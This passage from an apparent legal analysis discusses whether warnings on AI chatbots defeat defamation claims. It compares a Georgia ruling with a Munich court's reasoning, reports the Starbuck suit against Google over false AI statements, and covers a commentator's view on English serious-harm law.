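The courts still assumed different kinds of reader. According to Quinn Emanuel, the Georgia standard allows "time for reflection", and the court applied it to a journalist who had used that time well. LG München I assumed a reader who reads the summary quickly and moves on. A reflective reader may remember a general notice and allow for it, while a hurried one probably takes in only the plain sentence, so we can't infer much about one from a ruling about the other. The Munich court also didn't have to decide whether a prominent warning inside the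 summary would have changed the result.

Further cases may test whether warnings cancel the confidence that an AI's statements imply. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI. The ruling doesn't establish what readers understood or whether Google is liable.

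An English court might reject a claim like Walters's without considering disclaimers. Tedone points out that English law requires serious harm to a person's reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader didn't believe the statement. She also doubts that warnings will continue to matter as much as they did in Georgia. As people trust chatbots more and check them less, it will be harder to argue that a reasonable user doesn't take their output as fact, even with a warning on the screen.
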